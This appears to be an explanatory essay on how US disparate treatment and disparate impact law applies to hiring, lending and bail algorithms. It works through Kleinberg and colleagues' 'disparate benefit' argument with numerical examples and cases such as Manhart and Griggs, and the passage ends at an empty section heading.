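# Disparate treatment, disparate impact and disparate benefit: how algorithms fit the categories of antidiscrimination law

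## The two legal categories and the points where a protected trait can enter an algorithm

Antidiscrimination law in the United States forbids governments, employers, lenders, landlords and some others to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, religion or age, which lawyers call protected traits. It has two main categories. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a practice that is neutral on its face but disproportionately harms a protected group and lacks adequate justification. Both took shape in the 1960s and 1970s, when personnel managers and legislatures made the decisions. Employers, banks and courts now make many of the same decisions with algorithms that learn from past records. Lawyers disagree about how these systems fit the old categories, especially when a designer deliberately uses race or sex to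 improve predictions or make results fairer. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) added the term "disparate benefit" to the debate, for gains from better prediction that go disproportionately to disadvantaged groups. The term describes an effect and has no legal force as a claim or defence.

### Disparate treatment

Discrimination is easiest to prove when a rule explicitly names a protected trait. An employer who announces that no women may apply has treated people differently because of sex, and a court does not need to examine anyone's motives. Most disputes are harder because the rule mentions no protected trait, and the plaintiff argues that someone adopted it to keep a group out.

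In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much awareness of harm amounts to a discriminatory purpose. Massachusetts ranked every military veteran who passed a civil service examination above every non-veteran. Helen Feeney, a state employee and not a veteran, earned the third-highest mark on one examination in 1973 but ranked behind twelve male veterans, eleven of whom had scored lower. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so the legislators could hardly have failed to foresee that the law would favor men. The Court nevertheless upheld it, holding that a discriminatory purpose requires that the decision-maker chose the policy at least partly "because of" its effect on the group and not merely "in spite of" it. The Court also gave weight to the large number of men whom the preference put at a disadvantage. Of the men whom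 the state appointed between 1963 and 1973, 46% were not veterans.

*Feeney* was a constitutional case. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, courts often approach motive in stages. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes these stages. The plaintiff first shows that she belongs to a protected group, was qualified and did not get the job, which then stayed open or went to someone outside the group. The employer then offers a legitimate reason, and the plaintiff must prove that this reason is a pretext. This process assumes that somebody knows the real reason. Kleinberg and colleagues doubt that assumption, because psychologists have repeatedly found that people misreport the causes of their own choices without lying.

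An employer can commit disparate treatment without being hostile to women. He does so if he rates women lower because accurate data show that they leave the workforce more often than men. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and the main case on it is *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978).

The Department ran a pension plan for about 10,000 men and 2,000 women. It paid equal monthly pensions to men and women of the same age, seniority and salary. Women live longer on average, so the average woman's pension cost more, and the Department deducted 14.84% more from women's pay to cover the difference. Both sides accepted the difference in average lifespan, but the U.S. Supreme Court held the surcharge unlawful. Title VII protects "any individual", and many of the women would die sooner than the average man. Those women would have taken home less pay throughout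 their careers and received nothing in return. The Court wrote that "even a true generalization about the class" does not justify disadvantaging a person it does not fit.

The Department replied that without the surcharge the men would subsidise the women, and its arithmetic was right. The Court did not deny this, but answered that group insurance always works this way, with the healthy paying for the sick and unmarried workers paying for the pensions of married ones, and that Congress had ruled out sex as a ground for charging people differently. Title VII also contains no defence based on cost. The Court said an employer could still set aside equal sums for everyone and let each retiree buy the largest pension that sum would buy on the open market.

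A prediction algorithm is designed to produce true generalisations, often much finer ones than a mortality table, so after *Manhart* the accuracy of its predictions is no defence to a disparate treatment claim. It is less clear how far the case extends. The women who sued in *Manhart* had to pay the surcharge, whereas a model might take sex into account to correct an error that disadvantages women. Much of the disagreement over algorithms is about whether that difference matters legally.

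### Disparate impact

The second category, disparate impact, comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which concerned a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Until Title VII took effect on 2 July 1965, the company employed Black workers there only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the all-white operating departments. In 1965 it dropped that policy but made a high school diploma a condition of transfer out of Labor. On the day Title VII took effect, it also added two aptitude tests for new employees seeking jobs outside Labor. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of them.

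In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Court had no test figures from the plant, but it cited a decision in another case by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. There, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the same two.

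The justices accepted the lower courts' finding that there was no intention to discriminate, but still ruled for the workers. They held that good intent does not excuse procedures that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to ability to do the job. Duke Power had never studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted performance. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule and lacked a diploma were doing the work well and winning promotions, which was evidence that the requirements were unnecessary.

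In *Manhart*, the pension case, the Department argued that women as a group had lost nothing, since they would collect more in benefits. The Court replied that this might defeat a claim about effects but could not excuse a rule that charged each woman more because of her sex. Treatment can therefore be unlawful without any harmful impact on the group. *Griggs* was nearly the reverse, because the Court found an unlawful impact there without any proof of intent.

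The original text of Title VII did not provide for a disparate impact claim. Spiropoulos recounts in *Defining the Business Necessity Defense to the Disparate Impact Cause of Action* that the U.S. Supreme Court read one into the statute in 1971, at first placed a heavy burden on employers, and later lightened it. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court held that an employer need only produce evidence of a business justification, which left the plaintiff to persuade the court that the justification failed. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII and moved the burden of persuasion back to the employer. The resulting test, laid out in the Court's summary of *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), has three steps.

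1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. A lopsided workforce is not enough by itself, although the plaintiff may treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts are inseparable.
2. The employer may then demonstrate that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a security firm that requires its guards to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. If more women than men fail, the firm must show a strong connection between that speed and the work, and a judge who knows little about foot chases has to decide whether it has done so.
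3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available practice that serves its legitimate needs with less disparate impact. Lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative. In practice few outsiders know enough about a firm's workings to find one, and *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes this as a particularly severe hurdle.

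A well-known rule of thumb for the first step is the four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies issued in 1978. Suppose 600 people from group A and 400 from group B apply to a company, and the company chooses 180 from group A and 72 from group B.

| | Applicants | Chosen | Selection rate |
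|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| Group B | 400 | 72 | 18% |

Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6. That is below 0.8, so the gap counts as a sign of adverse impact under the rule. With group A's rate unchanged, the company would have had to choose 96 people from group B to reach a ratio of 0.8.

The Guidelines do not bind courts, and the ratio is crude because it ignores sample size. If a small firm hires three of ten applicants from one group and two of ten from another, the ratio is 0.67, but one more hire from the second group would have made it 1. Courts therefore also consider whether chance could explain the gap. In the larger example, the difference of 12 percentage points is about 4.3 standard errors, well above the two or three that courts commonly treat as evidence against chance. Even then, the employer can still justify the practice at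 the second step. The federal government has retreated from enforcing disparate impact law since 2025, but a presidential order cannot repeal a test that Congress wrote into the statute.

### Which law contains which category

All the federal civil rights statutes forbid disparate treatment. The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment also forbids it for state and local governments, and the Fifth Amendment does the same for the federal government. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that the Constitution prohibits only intentional discrimination, so a disparate impact alone does not violate it.

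Applicants to the District of Columbia police force had to score at least 40 out of 80 on Test 21, a test of vocabulary, reading and comprehension that the federal government used widely. Black applicants failed at four times the rate of white applicants. The appeals court applied the reasoning of *Griggs* and found a constitutional violation. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an official act is not unconstitutional solely because it has a racially disproportionate impact and that the plaintiff has to prove a discriminatory purpose. The justices described the Title VII standard as more probing than the constitutional one and left it to legislatures to extend it. A disparity can still be evidence of purpose, and an extreme one may be very strong evidence.

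Disparate impact claims therefore exist only where a statute supports them. Title VII and the Americans with Disabilities Act expressly allow them, and the Supreme Court has read them into the laws on age discrimination in employment (2005) and on housing discrimination (2015). Whether credit law allows them is more contested. A private employer that uses a biased test can face both disparate treatment and disparate impact claims under Title VII. So can a city police department, which is also bound by the Constitution. A plaintiff who challenges a court's bail algorithm on purely constitutional grounds has to prove discriminatory purpose, however large the racial gap in the algorithm's results.

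Courts review a government's open racial classifications much more strictly than its neutral rules with uneven effects. *Feeney* restates the settled principle that a racial classification is presumptively invalid whatever its motive. Judges apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard in constitutional law. The government must show a compelling interest and a classification narrowly tailored to it, meaning roughly that the classification relies on race no more than the interest requires. Classifications by sex face a somewhat easier test and must bear a close and substantial relationship to important governmental objectives. A neutral rule ordinarily needs only a rational basis. Whether a public agency's algorithm "classifies" anyone by race can therefore decide the case before a judge considers what the algorithm achieves. Strict scrutiny does not apply to a private company's hiring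 tool, which the statutes govern instead.

### Two accounts of what the law is for

Much of this doctrine is compatible with two different ideas of why discrimination is wrong. On the anticlassification account, sorting people by a protected trait is wrong, whoever gains from it. *Manhart*'s focus on the individual fits this account well. On this account, a neutral practice with uneven effects is suspicious mainly because it may conceal deliberate sorting. On the antisubordination account, practices that keep some groups below others are wrong. A diploma requirement can do that as effectively as an explicit exclusion, and sorting people to lift a group that others have held down is at least not the same wrong.

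Kleinberg and colleagues point out that disparate impact law can be justified in two ways. The first is as a way to detect hidden motives. A court that cannot tell what a manager was thinking may ask for a neutral justification and suspect a bad motive if none is offered. The second is as a way to dismantle something like a caste system, whatever the employer's motive. They concede that the doctrine does not go nearly that far, since an employer with a strong enough reason can keep a practice that has a disparate impact. *Griggs* contains language that supports each view. Chief Justice Burger wrote that employers may not "freeze" the results of earlier discrimination in place, and also that discriminatory preference for any group, "minority or majority", is exactly what Congress had outlawed.

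The two accounts lead to the same result in ordinary cases of exclusion, so judges have rarely had to choose between them. They lead to different results when an engineer uses race to remove an error that was hurting Black applicants, because she is both sorting people by race and weakening a barrier.

### How a screening algorithm is made

A screening algorithm helps somebody choose from a pool of candidates, such as applicants for a job or a loan, or defendants awaiting trial. Kleinberg and colleagues divide what people call "the algorithm" into two. The screener takes one person's file and returns a score, while the trainer produces the screener from past data. The distinction matters for the law because a protected trait can enter through either one, or through the human choices made before both.

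Suppose the company with the 1,000 applicants is hiring sales staff. Its engineers start with a table of past employees, one row each. They then choose a target, the outcome the algorithm will predict. The trainer needs a column of numbers, so they pick first-year sales rather than "a good worker". Kleinberg and colleagues use police recruitment to show that the choice of target has large consequences. A screener that predicts how many arrests an officer will make favours different recruits from one that predicts rapport with the community. Finally, the engineers decide which inputs the trainer may use, perhaps education, years of experience and ratings from former supervisors.

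The rest of the procedure is largely mechanical. Write *x* for an employee's inputs and *y* for that employee's actual sales. The trainer looks for a formula *f* that minimizes the average squared error, (*y* − *f*(*x*))², across the past employees. This process sets the weight of each input, so experience gets a lot of weight if experienced people sell more, and handedness gets none if left-handed people sell the same amount as others. The engineers then check the formula on a hold-out set, which is a set of records they kept from the trainer, because a formula can fit old data closely and still fail on new people. Finally, the company scores each applicant and chooses everyone for whom *f*(*x*) is at least some cut-off *t*.

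The procedure finds whatever patterns the data contain, including unfair ones. If a hostile workplace held women's sales down, the records show lower sales for women, and the trainer cannot identify the cause. Deleting the column for sex or race does not remove these patterns. Neighbourhood and high school are closely correlated with race in a segregated country, so a formula that excludes race may use them as proxies. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that regulators should concentrate on the people who choose the target, the inputs and the data. They limit the argument to systems whose trainer, screener and data are stored and can be inspected later, which excludes services whose models change constantly, such as online advertising.

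### Six uses of a protected trait

An algorithm is trait-blind if its engineers build and run it without the protected trait. "Trait-aware" is vague unless one specifies the stage at which the trait enters. There are six main possibilities, and the sales company could adopt any of them.

1. Measuring results by group. The company runs its 1,000 applicants through the screener and compares the selection rates, 30% and 18%. It keeps the group data in a separate file, and no applicant's score depends on them.

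2. Choosing the target or the data with group effects in mind. The company looks into the gap and learns that managers used to give the best sales territories to employees from group A. Raw sales therefore understate what people from group B can do. It changes the target to sales relative to the average for the territory and trains again. Concern about the groups guided the choice of *y*, but neither the trainer nor the screener receives anyone's group.

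3. Choosing between models by their group results. Many different formulas may predict about equally well. Suppose the engineers build two with the same error on the hold-out set. One picks 180 applicants from group A and 72 from group B. The other picks 162 and 90, which makes the rates 27% and 22.5% and the ratio 0.83. The company adopts the second formula because of those figures.

4. Using the trait in training but not when deciding. The engineers give the trainer each past employee's group and tell it to minimise the prediction error plus a penalty for any gap between the groups' average scores. The finished screener takes only education, experience and ratings, so two applicants with the same file get the same score. The weights on those inputs are nevertheless different from the ones that a trait-blind trainer would have found.

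5. Using the trait as an input when deciding. Suppose former supervisors rate people from group B too harshly, and the records show that a group B employee with a rating of 3 sells as much as a group A employee with a 4. A screener that receives the applicant's group can allow for this. Without the group, it has to give a 3 the same meaning for everybody. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same point with biased teachers' letters in college admissions. The price is that two applicants whose files are otherwise identical may get different scores.

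6. Setting different cut-offs by group. The company leaves the scores alone but chooses applicants from group A at 70 and above and applicants from group B at 64 and above. Of two people who score 66, one gets the job and the other does not.

The last two can produce identical results. If a screener that knows the applicant's group adds six points to every score in group B, a single cut-off of 70 selects the same people as the separate cut-offs of 70 and 64. But a screener that uses the trait as an input adjusts scores only as far as the data on past performance support, and other data could lead it to lower group B's scores instead. With separate cut-offs, the company chooses the six-point gap itself to get the result it wants.

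## The case for disparate benefit

The phrase "disparate benefit" comes from the part of *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* about using algorithms to promote equity. Kleinberg and colleagues make two claims there. The first is that more accurate prediction can help disadvantaged groups even if the algorithm has no data on race or sex. The second is that an algorithm sometimes treats these groups better when it does have that data. "Disparate benefit" refers only to the gains in the first claim, which come from predicting better than humans can. The legal trouble comes from giving the algorithm access to race or sex, so a lawyer could reject the second claim completely and still accept the first.

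### Better prediction without the trait

People who predict badly often protect themselves with blanket rules. A landlord who cannot tell which tenants will miss rent may ask everyone for the first and last month's rent in advance. Affluent tenants hardly notice, but a poor family may have to move in with someone else or even become homeless. With better predictions the landlord could relax the demand, and poor families would gain most. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar argument about car loans, where interest rates are high partly because many borrowers do not pay. They admit that these examples are somewhat conjectural, and the main evidence is about bail. Better prediction also identifies tenants who will probably miss a payment, and a landlord may turn them away, so the overall effect on poor families is not obvious.

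New York law required judges to decide on pretrial release by predicting whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers used five years of New York City cases that continued past arraignment, the first court hearing, to train a model to predict missed court dates. The model used the defendant's age, current charge and prior record, but not race. The judges' decisions partly agreed with the model's predictions, but the judges jailed many people it rated low-risk and released many it rated high-risk. They seem to have given too much weight to the current charge and too little to the prior record.

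Correcting these mistakes can reduce the number of people in jail without increasing missed court dates. Suppose a judge has released a man with a 60% chance of missing court and jailed three people with a 20% chance each. Jailing him and releasing them would put two fewer people in jail and leave the expected number of missed dates unchanged. When the researchers let the model make all the decisions, the jail population fell by 42% with no increase in missed court dates. In a city where about 50,000 people spend time in jail each year, that means roughly 20,000 fewer people jailed.

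The 42% figure is a difficult estimate to make. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) point out in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the source of the figure, that earlier judges' decisions generated the data. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released, so the researchers had to infer it from defendants who were released. Judges may also have noticed things in the courtroom that no file records. The simulation also assumes that judges would follow the model, which they might not do even if its predictions are good.

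Missing outcomes of this kind can bias a model in either direction. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by competent women and hires only the women who interviewed badly. An algorithm trained on his employees will underrate women. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the opposite case. If judges hold Black defendants to a stricter standard, the Black defendants they release are safer on average than the white ones, and an algorithm trained on released defendants will learn that. The judges' prejudice then makes the algorithm more favourable to Black defendants, to the extent that its inputs let it tell the groups apart.

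The benefit in the bail simulation is "disparate" because Black and Hispanic defendants account for nearly 90% of jail spells in New York, so they would get most of the gain from almost any large reduction. This can happen even if the relative gap between groups stays the same. If 20% of one group's defendants and 10% of another's go to jail, and both rates fall by 42%, they become 11.6% and 5.8%. The first group gains more, but its members are still twice as likely to be jailed. Since disparate impact law usually compares rates, a new system could produce a large disparate benefit and have the same relative disparity as the old one.

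An algorithm can also benefit people it does not screen. Kleinberg and colleagues cite work suggesting that police departments could use predictions to avoid hiring officers who would later attract complaints of abuse. This would help disadvantaged residents, who suffer most of the police misconduct. Pupils in poor districts would likewise benefit if predictions helped schools choose better teachers.

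### Giving the algorithm the trait

To support the claim about access, Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a company that wants to assign its best salespeople to its most lucrative clients. Managers rate the whole sales force. Their ratings of men contain useful information, but the managers give every woman the lowest possible rating, which is itself unlawful disparate treatment.

The original example has no numbers, so suppose there are 100 men, 100 women and 100 places. Managers rate 50 of the men high, and those men would sell 120 each on average. They rate the other 50 men low, and those men would average 80. They rate all the women low, although the women would average 100, the same as the men overall.

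A model without data on sex can only separate the 50 people with high ratings from the 150 with low ones. The low-rated people sell (50 × 80 + 100 × 100) / 150 = 93.3 on average, so the model gives each of them that score. The company takes the 50 high-rated men and must fill 50 more places from 150 people with the same score. If it draws lots, it can expect to choose about 33 women and 17 low-rated men, and expected sales are 50 × 120 + 50 × 93.3, or about 10,667.

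With sex as an input, the model can learn that a low rating predicts sales of 80 for a man but carries no information about a woman, so it scores every woman 100. The company takes the high-rated men and 50 of the women, and sales rise to 11,000.

If the company threw away its biased ratings, as some might argue it should, it would also pick equal numbers of men and women in the example, because everyone would have a predicted value of 100 and the company would pick at random. But this would cost the company money, because the ratings helped it choose among men.

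| What the model receives | Women chosen | Men chosen | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 33 | 67 | 10,667 |
| Neither ratings nor sex | 50 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Ratings and sex | 50 | 50 | 11,000 |

Kleinberg and colleagues add that in many fields, little information would be left if decision-makers ignored everything that might be biased. A mortgage lender who ignored income, assets and repayment history for this reason would have no basis for a decision. The researchers think an algorithm is more likely than a person to find out which information means different things for different groups.

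The legal difficulty is the 17 or so men who have a place under the blind model and lose it when the company adds sex as an input. Their files are identical to those of the women who replace them. The company can reply that these men only looked competitive because biased managers had put better salespeople in the same category. That would be true on average, but the average of 80 includes some low-rated men who would sell more than 100. Such a man loses his place because of a true generalisation about low-rated men, and in *Manhart*, the pension case, a true generalisation was no defence. Unlike the employer in *Manhart*, though, the company is correcting a mistake made by its own managers.

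The repair is also incomplete. With sex as an input, the model learns to ignore the women's ratings, but it still lacks the information that fair ratings would have contained, so the 50 women who get places are not the best 50. In the original example the company also has everyone's past sales, which would help it choose among the women.

This argument depends on sales figures that fairly reflect ability. Suppose managers also kept women away from good clients, so that the records show average sales of 75 for women who would have sold 100 with the same chances. The blind model now predicts sales of 76.7 for low-rated people, and about 33 women still get places. The model that uses sex predicts 75 for the women, ranks them below the low-rated men at 80, and selects no women. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that access to the trait will not always help and that the algorithm needs adequate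 training data. How often it helps is an empirical question that researchers have studied in medicine and credit.

In another of their examples, Black and white residents of an imaginary city commit crimes at the same rate and the police catch every offender, but half of all arrests of Black residents are false. Black residents therefore have twice as many arrests for the same conduct. A race-blind model that predicts missed court dates from prior arrests will overstate Black defendants' risk. A model that uses race can learn from the data to give less weight to each arrest of a Black defendant, so its predictions for the two groups come out equal.

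This example is in slight tension with the bail simulation, whose model uses prior record but not race, as does the model that makes errors in the imaginary city. Kleinberg and colleagues do not claim that New York's records are distorted in this way. If they are, the model could cut the jail population and still overrate the risk of the Black defendants who remain there.

### The college admissions simulation

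Kleinberg and colleagues call their next example more controversial. Two students score 1,100 on the SAT, the college entrance test. One comes from New Trier, an affluent area north of Chicago with a median family income of $145,000 and some of the best public schools in the country. The other comes from Englewood, on the city's South Side, where the median is under $20,000 and the homicide rate is among the city's highest. Kleinberg and colleagues think the Englewood student has obviously had to overcome more to reach the same score. An algorithm without information about the students' backgrounds has to treat the two scores as equivalent.

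Many readers will object that the college should consider neighbourhood and leave race out. The paper answers that race itself is sometimes a relevant predictor. The SAT example does not establish this, because income and address seem to account for most of the disadvantage it describes. The example also assumes that the effort behind a score predicts how well a student will do in college, which is not always true. Only data can show whether a student who worked harder for 1,100 is likely to get better grades than the score suggests, or worse ones because her school left gaps in what she learned.

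Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, concluded that including race in a predictive model can increase both equity and efficiency. They used a federal survey that followed a national sample of pupils from eighth grade in 1988 until 2000, and kept only those who had attended a four-year college, which left 4,274 white students and 469 Black students. Their models used high school grades, test results and similar information to predict whether a student's college grade average would fall below 2.75, a little under a B. About 18% of the white students and 30% of the Black students fell below it. They then simulated a college that admitted half of the sample.

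The researchers compared three models. The first had no information on race. The second used race to adjust the inputs, such as test scores and grades, so that their averages were equal for Black and white students. The third took race as an input. The researchers held the academic quality of the admitted class fixed, letting 14% of admitted students fall below a 2.75 GPA, and measured how many Black students each model could admit. The Black share of the class was 7% with the race-blind model, 11% with the adjusted inputs and 19% with the race-aware model.

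Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the difference to ranking errors. High school results predict college results differently for Black and white students, and white students are nine-tenths of the data, so a race-blind model mostly fits the pattern for white students and ranks some Black students in the wrong order. It placed certain Black students in the second-riskiest tenth, while the race-aware model placed them in the safest tenth, and they say the race-aware model was right. A college that used the blind model would turn away strong Black applicants and admit weaker ones in their place. Equalising the average inputs does not fix this, because it shifts every Black student's test score by the same amount and leaves their order mostly unchanged.

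According to the note to the paper's graph, the researchers ranked white and Black applicants on separate lists for each model, and went down the Black list until they reached the share they wanted. The percentages come from those separate lists. The race-aware result therefore combines use 5 from the earlier list (the trait as an input) with use 6 (different cut-offs by group). Even the "blind" model leaves race out only when it makes predictions, because the college must know each applicant's race to put her on the right list. A court that objected to separate lists would object to all three results, including the 7%.

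It is hard to say how much of the increase from 7% to 19% comes from better prediction. Half of the sample is about 2,370 students, so an admitted class of that size that is 19% Black would include about 450 of the 469 Black students in the data. The count would differ somewhat if the researchers weighted the survey responses. When nearly all of these students are admitted, ranking them more accurately makes very little difference. The comparison of rankings also spreads the 469 students over a ten-by-ten grid, which leaves fewer than five per cell on average. All of them had already got into a four-year college, so they are not a typical pool of applicants. The simulation is decent evidence that the same high school record can mean different things for different groups, but much weaker evidence for any particular number.

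### Where a disparity comes from

Before deciding whether an algorithm discriminates, one would like to know why its scores differ between groups. Kleinberg and colleagues offer a formula for this in an appendix. Write *x* for everything true about an applicant, *p*(*x*) for the fraction of the advantaged group with those characteristics and *q*(*x*) for the fraction of the disadvantaged group. For any score *v*, the gap between the group averages is

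*D*(*v*) = Σ [*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)] *v*(*x*),

where the sum runs over all possible *x*. The designer starts from true productivity *f* and departs from it in three steps. She picks a measurable target *g*, which may not be the same as *f*. She then works with a limited set of inputs *r*(*x*), so that the best she could do is some function *h* of those inputs. Finally she has to estimate *h* from a finite set of training data, and gets *t*. The gap in the final scores is then

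*D*(*t*∘*r*) = *D*(*f*) + [*D*(*g*) − *D*(*f*)] + [*D*(*h*∘*r*) − *D*(*g*)] + [*D*(*t*∘*r*) − *D*(*h*∘*r*)],

where *t*∘*r* just means applying *t* to the inputs *r*(*x*). The opening term is the real difference in productivity, which the authors call structural disadvantage. The brackets contain the bias from the target, from the inputs and from training, in that order.

In the sales company example, men and women are equally productive, so *D*(*f*) is 0, and with accurate sales figures *D*(*g*) is also 0. The blind model gives men an average score of 106.7 and women 93.3, a gap of 13.3. If there are enough data to ignore training error, the whole gap comes from the inputs, and adding sex to them reduces it to 0. In the version where the records understate women's sales, the target contributes a gap of 25. The blind model's scores differ by only 21.7, because pooling women with low-rated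 men happens to offset some of the bias. Adding sex to the inputs removes that offset and raises the gap to 25. In that case the company should have corrected its target and left the inputs unchanged.

The formula is algebraically trivial. It holds for any numbers, because every term except the last *D*(*t*∘*r*) cancels. An investigator can still use it as a checklist, but the designer never observes *f*, so she cannot separate real differences in productivity from bias in the target unless she has some better measure of productivity. The "structural disadvantage" term, *D*(*f*), also includes the effects of past disadvantage. If one group went to worse schools, the effect counts here, as a disparity that existed before the algorithm. Supporters of the antisubordination account, who hold that the law should break down group hierarchies, may well think this term matters most.

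### Changing the decision rule and keeping the inputs

In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) consider a public official who builds her own algorithm to help fill a fixed number of places. She wants good outcomes, but gives extra weight to good outcomes in the disadvantaged group. They prove that she should give the algorithm every predictive input, including group membership, and let her concern for equity affect only the cut-offs. They therefore argue that such an official would be mistaken to build equity into the model by removing race, removing inputs that correlate with race, or penalising unequal predictions.

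She gains most by admitting people in order of weight multiplied by predicted outcome. Suppose the weight is 1 for group A and 1.25 for group B, and the last person she admits from group A has a predicted outcome of 100. She should then admit people from group B down to a predicted outcome of 80, since 1.25 × 80 = 100. A stronger concern for equity lowers that cut-off further, but it gives her no reason to want a less accurate prediction of who will reach 80. In the college simulation, the blind model ranked applicants in the wrong order, and a lower cut-off would reach further down its list without correcting that order.

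Surprisingly, the result holds even when the training data are biased, as in the example of the understated sales. The official in the model corrects the predictions according to her beliefs about how the measured outcome relates to the real one. If she thinks the records understate women's sales by 25, she adds 25. She should ignore the data only if she believes they contain no information about the real outcome. This is valid, but it assumes that she has a reasonable idea of the size of the bias, which people often disagree about in practice. The result is also not much help where nobody has defined the right outcome to predict. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their shorter paper, citing a widely used American health algorithm that produced large racial disparities because it predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were.

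Private companies differ because some of them may want to discriminate. In a model by Rambachan and colleagues, the regulator can only ban particular inputs. Without algorithms, letting employers consider more characteristics improves their predictions, but prejudiced employers can use the extra ones to screen people out. The best rules then ban the use of group membership and limit the use of other characteristics, roughly as existing law does. If companies use algorithms and must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can see which characteristics predict performance. She can then allow exactly those, and discrimination in the model falls to zero. Disclosing the decision rule alone does not help, because she still cannot tell why a company uses a given input.

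The optimal rule in the paper's proof still bans the use of group membership, although the summary at the head of the paper says that private actors can use any predictive characteristic, which could be read as support for letting employers use race or sex. The ban depends on an assumption that two people with the same relevant characteristics have the same expected outcome whatever their group. That assumption fails when managers are biased, because a low rating then means something different for a woman than for a man. The model of private regulation therefore does not cover the case in which access to the trait is supposed to help most. The paper does favour using the trait when the decision-maker is a well-meaning official, but it recommends separate cut-offs by group, which a court would probably find harder to accept than the trait as an input.

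### What the authors ask of the law

Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require organisations to store the components of their algorithms, including the training data, and to make them available for examination and experiment. They warn that without such rules, algorithms could make discrimination harder to detect than it is now. The rules would let a plaintiff run tests that are impossible with a human manager. She could change one item in an applicant's file and see whether the decision changes. She could also train her own model on the company's data. If it predicted much better than the company's model, that would suggest that somebody had tampered with the company's model or had put little effort into building it.

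Kleinberg and colleagues sketch how this might work in a trial. A real estate company has hired fewer women than men, and its managers say that they care about experience. Without an algorithm, the plaintiff has to hope that a manager reveals something damaging under questioning. With one, her experts find that the model treats men and women with the same file alike, but that the company chose to have it predict first-year sales, a target that disadvantages women. They then show that predicting sales over two years would avoid this disadvantage and cost the company almost nothing, so the company would find it hard to defend its choice. This is an ordinary disparate impact case with a less discriminatory alternative, and it does not require giving the algorithm anyone's sex.

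The paper concedes that keeping records could be expensive, especially for systems that change constantly, such as web search. It compares this record-keeping to the rules after the 2008 financial crisis that made firms record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. Public agencies often buy their algorithms from companies that want to keep the details secret. Some agencies cannot pay for updates, so their algorithms keep making predictions from old data after conditions have changed.

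In return for this scrutiny, the authors suggest that the law might be more permissive about inputs, including protected traits. In their view, the ban on considering race exists largely because nobody can check what a human being does with it. If an investigator can check the target, the data and the training, part of the reason for the ban disappears. On the anticlassification account, the main objection is to the sorting itself, so better records would not change much.

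Kleinberg and colleagues do not propose a general permission to use protected traits. They treat it as plainly unlawful for an algorithm to prefer men because women leave their jobs sooner, or to prefer white salespeople because customers buy more from them. Yet the trait improves the prediction in both cases, as it does with the biased ratings. A legal rule that allowed the use of the trait with biased ratings but forbade the other two uses would have to depend on which group gains, or on whether the trait corrects an error in the data, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not draft such a rule.

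They also decline to say whether existing law permits what they recommend. They called the legal status of race-aware algorithms unclear even though colleges could then still consider race for the sake of diversity, which the U.S. Supreme Court largely ended in 2023. They expected courts to be "very uncomfortable" with explicit use of race, but thought that for algorithms this discomfort "might well be a mistake".

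## The view that using the trait is unlawful disparate treatment

Many lawyers think courts that objected to race-aware algorithms would be applying the law, though Kleinberg and colleagues suspected those courts would be wrong. On this view, an employer who gives a hiring algorithm each applicant's race or sex is treating people differently because of race or sex, which Title VII forbids even if the predictions improve and a disadvantaged group gains.

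The argument starts with the applicant who is made worse off. At the sales company with 100 places to fill, giving the model data on sex cut a low-rated man's chance of a place from one in three to zero and raised the chance of a woman with an identical file to one in two. The company can answer that low-rated men sell less than women on average, but under *Manhart* an accurate average is no defence.

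Under a clause in the U.S. Code (1995) that Congress added in 1991, the man establishes a violation by showing that sex was a motivating factor, even if other factors also counted. If the company proves that it would have rejected him anyway, it has still violated the law, but a court cannot award him damages or the job. Motive is usually hard to prove, but with an algorithm, an expert can train the model with and without the column for sex and compare the results. The records that Kleinberg and colleagues want companies to keep would make his case easier to prove.

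The company has few defences. Under Title VII, business necessity can justify a disparate impact but not intentional discrimination, so the company cannot rely on its higher sales. A narrow exception lets an employer consider sex, religion or national origin where the normal operation of the business requires it, but the exception does not cover race. Good motives are no defence either. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a battery manufacturer had explicitly discriminated by sex when it kept fertile women out of jobs that involved exposure to lead, even though it did so to protect any children they might conceive.

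### The 1991 ban on adjusting scores

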